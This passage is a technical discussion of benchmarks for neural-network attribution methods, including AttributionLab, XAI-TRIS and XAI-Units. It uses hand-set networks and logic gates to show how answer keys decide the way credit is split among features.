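Hand-set networks can also be used to test attribution methods. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues built AttributionLab for this purpose, with image networks whose weights they set by hand. A trained network is less suitable for such a test because it might not have used the features that the answer key marks as relevant.

The main network finds the most common colour in an image. It detects certain colours, counts the pixels of each, and converts the counts into probabilities. Pixels of the winning colour raise its probability and pixels of the other colours lower it, so the answer key assigns 1 to the former, −1 to the latter, and 0 to background pixels. Another network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by a fixed number, usually 30. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, which makes it similar in size to a small trained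 image classifier.

Zhang and colleagues designed the networks so that adding or removing any relevant pixel has the same effect, which is why the key can give all of them credit of the same size. They scored each method by its $F_1$, which combines precision (how much of the credit goes to relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the key the credit covers), and set the pass mark at 0.5.

- DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, passed when only the location of the credit counted, but failed when the sign counted too.
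- Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, a dark grey that looks almost the same.
- LIME, which gives credit to whole regions of an image, passed or failed depending on how another program had divided the image into regions.
- GradCAM and IBA, which only look for positive contributions, passed on the positive pixels.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately caused the failure with the black baseline by adding units that respond unpredictably to any colour outside the design, to imitate a trained network on unfamiliar inputs. The same units made a popular kind of test less reliable. These tests judge explanations without a key by adding or removing pixels and measuring how the output changes. The table shows how well three of them agreed with the key's ranking of the methods, where 1 is perfect agreement.

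| Test | With the extra units | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Add pixels in order of credit | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Remove pixels in order of credit | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Remove random sets of pixels | 0.65 | 0.81 |

So AttributionLab can detect a bad baseline or credit on the background. It can't determine how to share a joint effect, and the remainder network shows why. If we divided by 2 instead of 30, this network would be an XOR gate with one input per pixel. With a divisor of 30 and 100 white pixels, the output is 10, and the Shapley value with a black baseline gives each white pixel 0.1. With 90 white pixels, the output is 0, and each gets 0. The key gives each white pixel 1 in both cases, because each one counts towards the total.

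The scoring removes most of the remaining information about shares. Before comparing credits with the key, Zhang and colleagues divide the positive credits by the largest positive one, and do the same with the negative credits. On a two-input AND gate whose key is 1 and 1, this scoring would give the following results when signs don't count:

| Credits | After rescaling | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
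| 1, 1 (removal) | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2, −1 | 1, −1 | 1 |
| 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 1/2 | 0.86 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.67 |

All of them pass the test. The equal split scores higher than a split of 2/3 and 1/3 only because the key treats both inputs equally. The test is much better at detecting credit given to unused inputs. If we added ten inputs that do nothing and a method gave all twelve the same credit, its score would drop to 0.29.

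### Relevant features or exact shares?

Other benchmarks use logic gates directly, and most of their keys also mark which features are relevant but not how much credit each deserves. Tritscher and colleagues tested eight methods on AND, OR and XOR data in 2020. According to the University of Würzburg's *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), many of the methods failed on XOR, and results on the easier functions got worse as those became more complex. The data sets contain all 4,096 combinations of 12 Boolean features, and the university describes the key as a column listing the relevant features for each combination.

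A failure on such a key isn't necessarily a mistake in the method, because the exact Shapley values of XOR at (1,1) are 0 even for the relevant inputs.

XAI-TRIS presents XOR as an image classification task. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses a version with 40,000 images, each with a T-shaped pattern near one corner and an L-shaped pattern near the opposite one. Either pattern can be positive or negative, and the label depends on whether their signs match. The correct explanation is defined as the set of pixels that the two shapes cover. The scoring also puts less emphasis on relevant pixels that a method misses, so it is little help in deciding how to divide credit between the shapes.

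XAI-Units, by contrast, has exact numerical answer keys. For its AND and OR networks, Lee and colleagues code inputs and outputs as 1 and −1 and divide the change in output equally among the responsible inputs. When all ten inputs of an AND gate are on, the key gives each one 2/10. Integrated gradients had no error on these networks. But if the test had used $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-2)$ and still divided the credit equally, integrated gradients would have had an error of 1/6 on each input.

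Other keys in XAI-Units depend on adding the features in a fixed order. In one test, a second feature cancels the effect of the first, for instance when a fever drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. The key adds the cancelled feature first. If that feature's effect alone is 1, it gets 1 and the cancelling feature gets −1. In another test, a second feature changes the weight of the first, and the key adds the second feature first. Adding the second feature first in the cancellation test would give both features 0.

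The gradient-based methods also returned credits of 0 and 0 in the cancellation test, which Lee and colleagues treat as a limitation of those methods. The mean squared error was 0.175 for the gradient-based methods and 0.055 for Shapley value sampling. Exact Shapley values average the two orders and give 1/2 and −1/2, which are half as far from the key as 0 and 0. Their squared error should therefore be about a quarter as large, and the measured ratio of 0.31 is close to that. Much of the advantage of Shapley sampling in this test therefore comes from the order that the key uses.

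In the test with the changing weight, the ranking reversed. On the hand-set network, integrated gradients had no error and Shapley sampling had an error of 0.073. On networks trained for the same task, Shapley sampling's error barely changed, at 0.074, but integrated gradients' error rose to 0.084. The trained networks weren't perfect, which may explain part of the increase. Still, a method that depends on behaviour between the corners can easily do well on one network and badly on another that performs the same task.

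A feature can matter because its value is 0, as with a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues write that a method should ideally give such a feature credit. But their printed formula for the key replaces the feature with a baseline of 0, which leaves its value unchanged, so its credit is 0.

### Errors that a gate can expose

Some results in these benchmarks don't depend on how credit for an interaction is split. In one XAI-Units network, certain inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, which leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Any method that satisfies the dummy requirement should give these inputs a credit of 0. The version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used software library, gave them credits with a mean square of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalization step at the wrong point. When they applied it where DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended,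 the error fell to 0.

Larger hand-built networks can expose similar problems. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) derives its answer key from a convolutional network with hand-set weights. In *BEAM*, presented in August 2026, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) extend the approach to vision transformers and find that attribution methods highlighted every instance of a concept in an image even when only some of them contributed to the output. This is a clear error if the other instances have no effect in any combination. But if they are spare inputs to an OR gate, removing them one at a time would also show no effect, and a method that credits them may be right.

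With gates, we can check for such cases by hand. We can test whether an unused input gets credit, whether the credits add up to the total that the method guarantees, and whether a program's output matches the formula it implements. An AND gate with a third, disconnected input is enough for all three checks. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both pass them on $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-2)$, but the Shapley value splits the credit 1/2 and 1/2, while integrated gradients splits it 2/3 and 1/3. To rank the two methods, a benchmark's designer would have to choose one of these splits as the correct answer.
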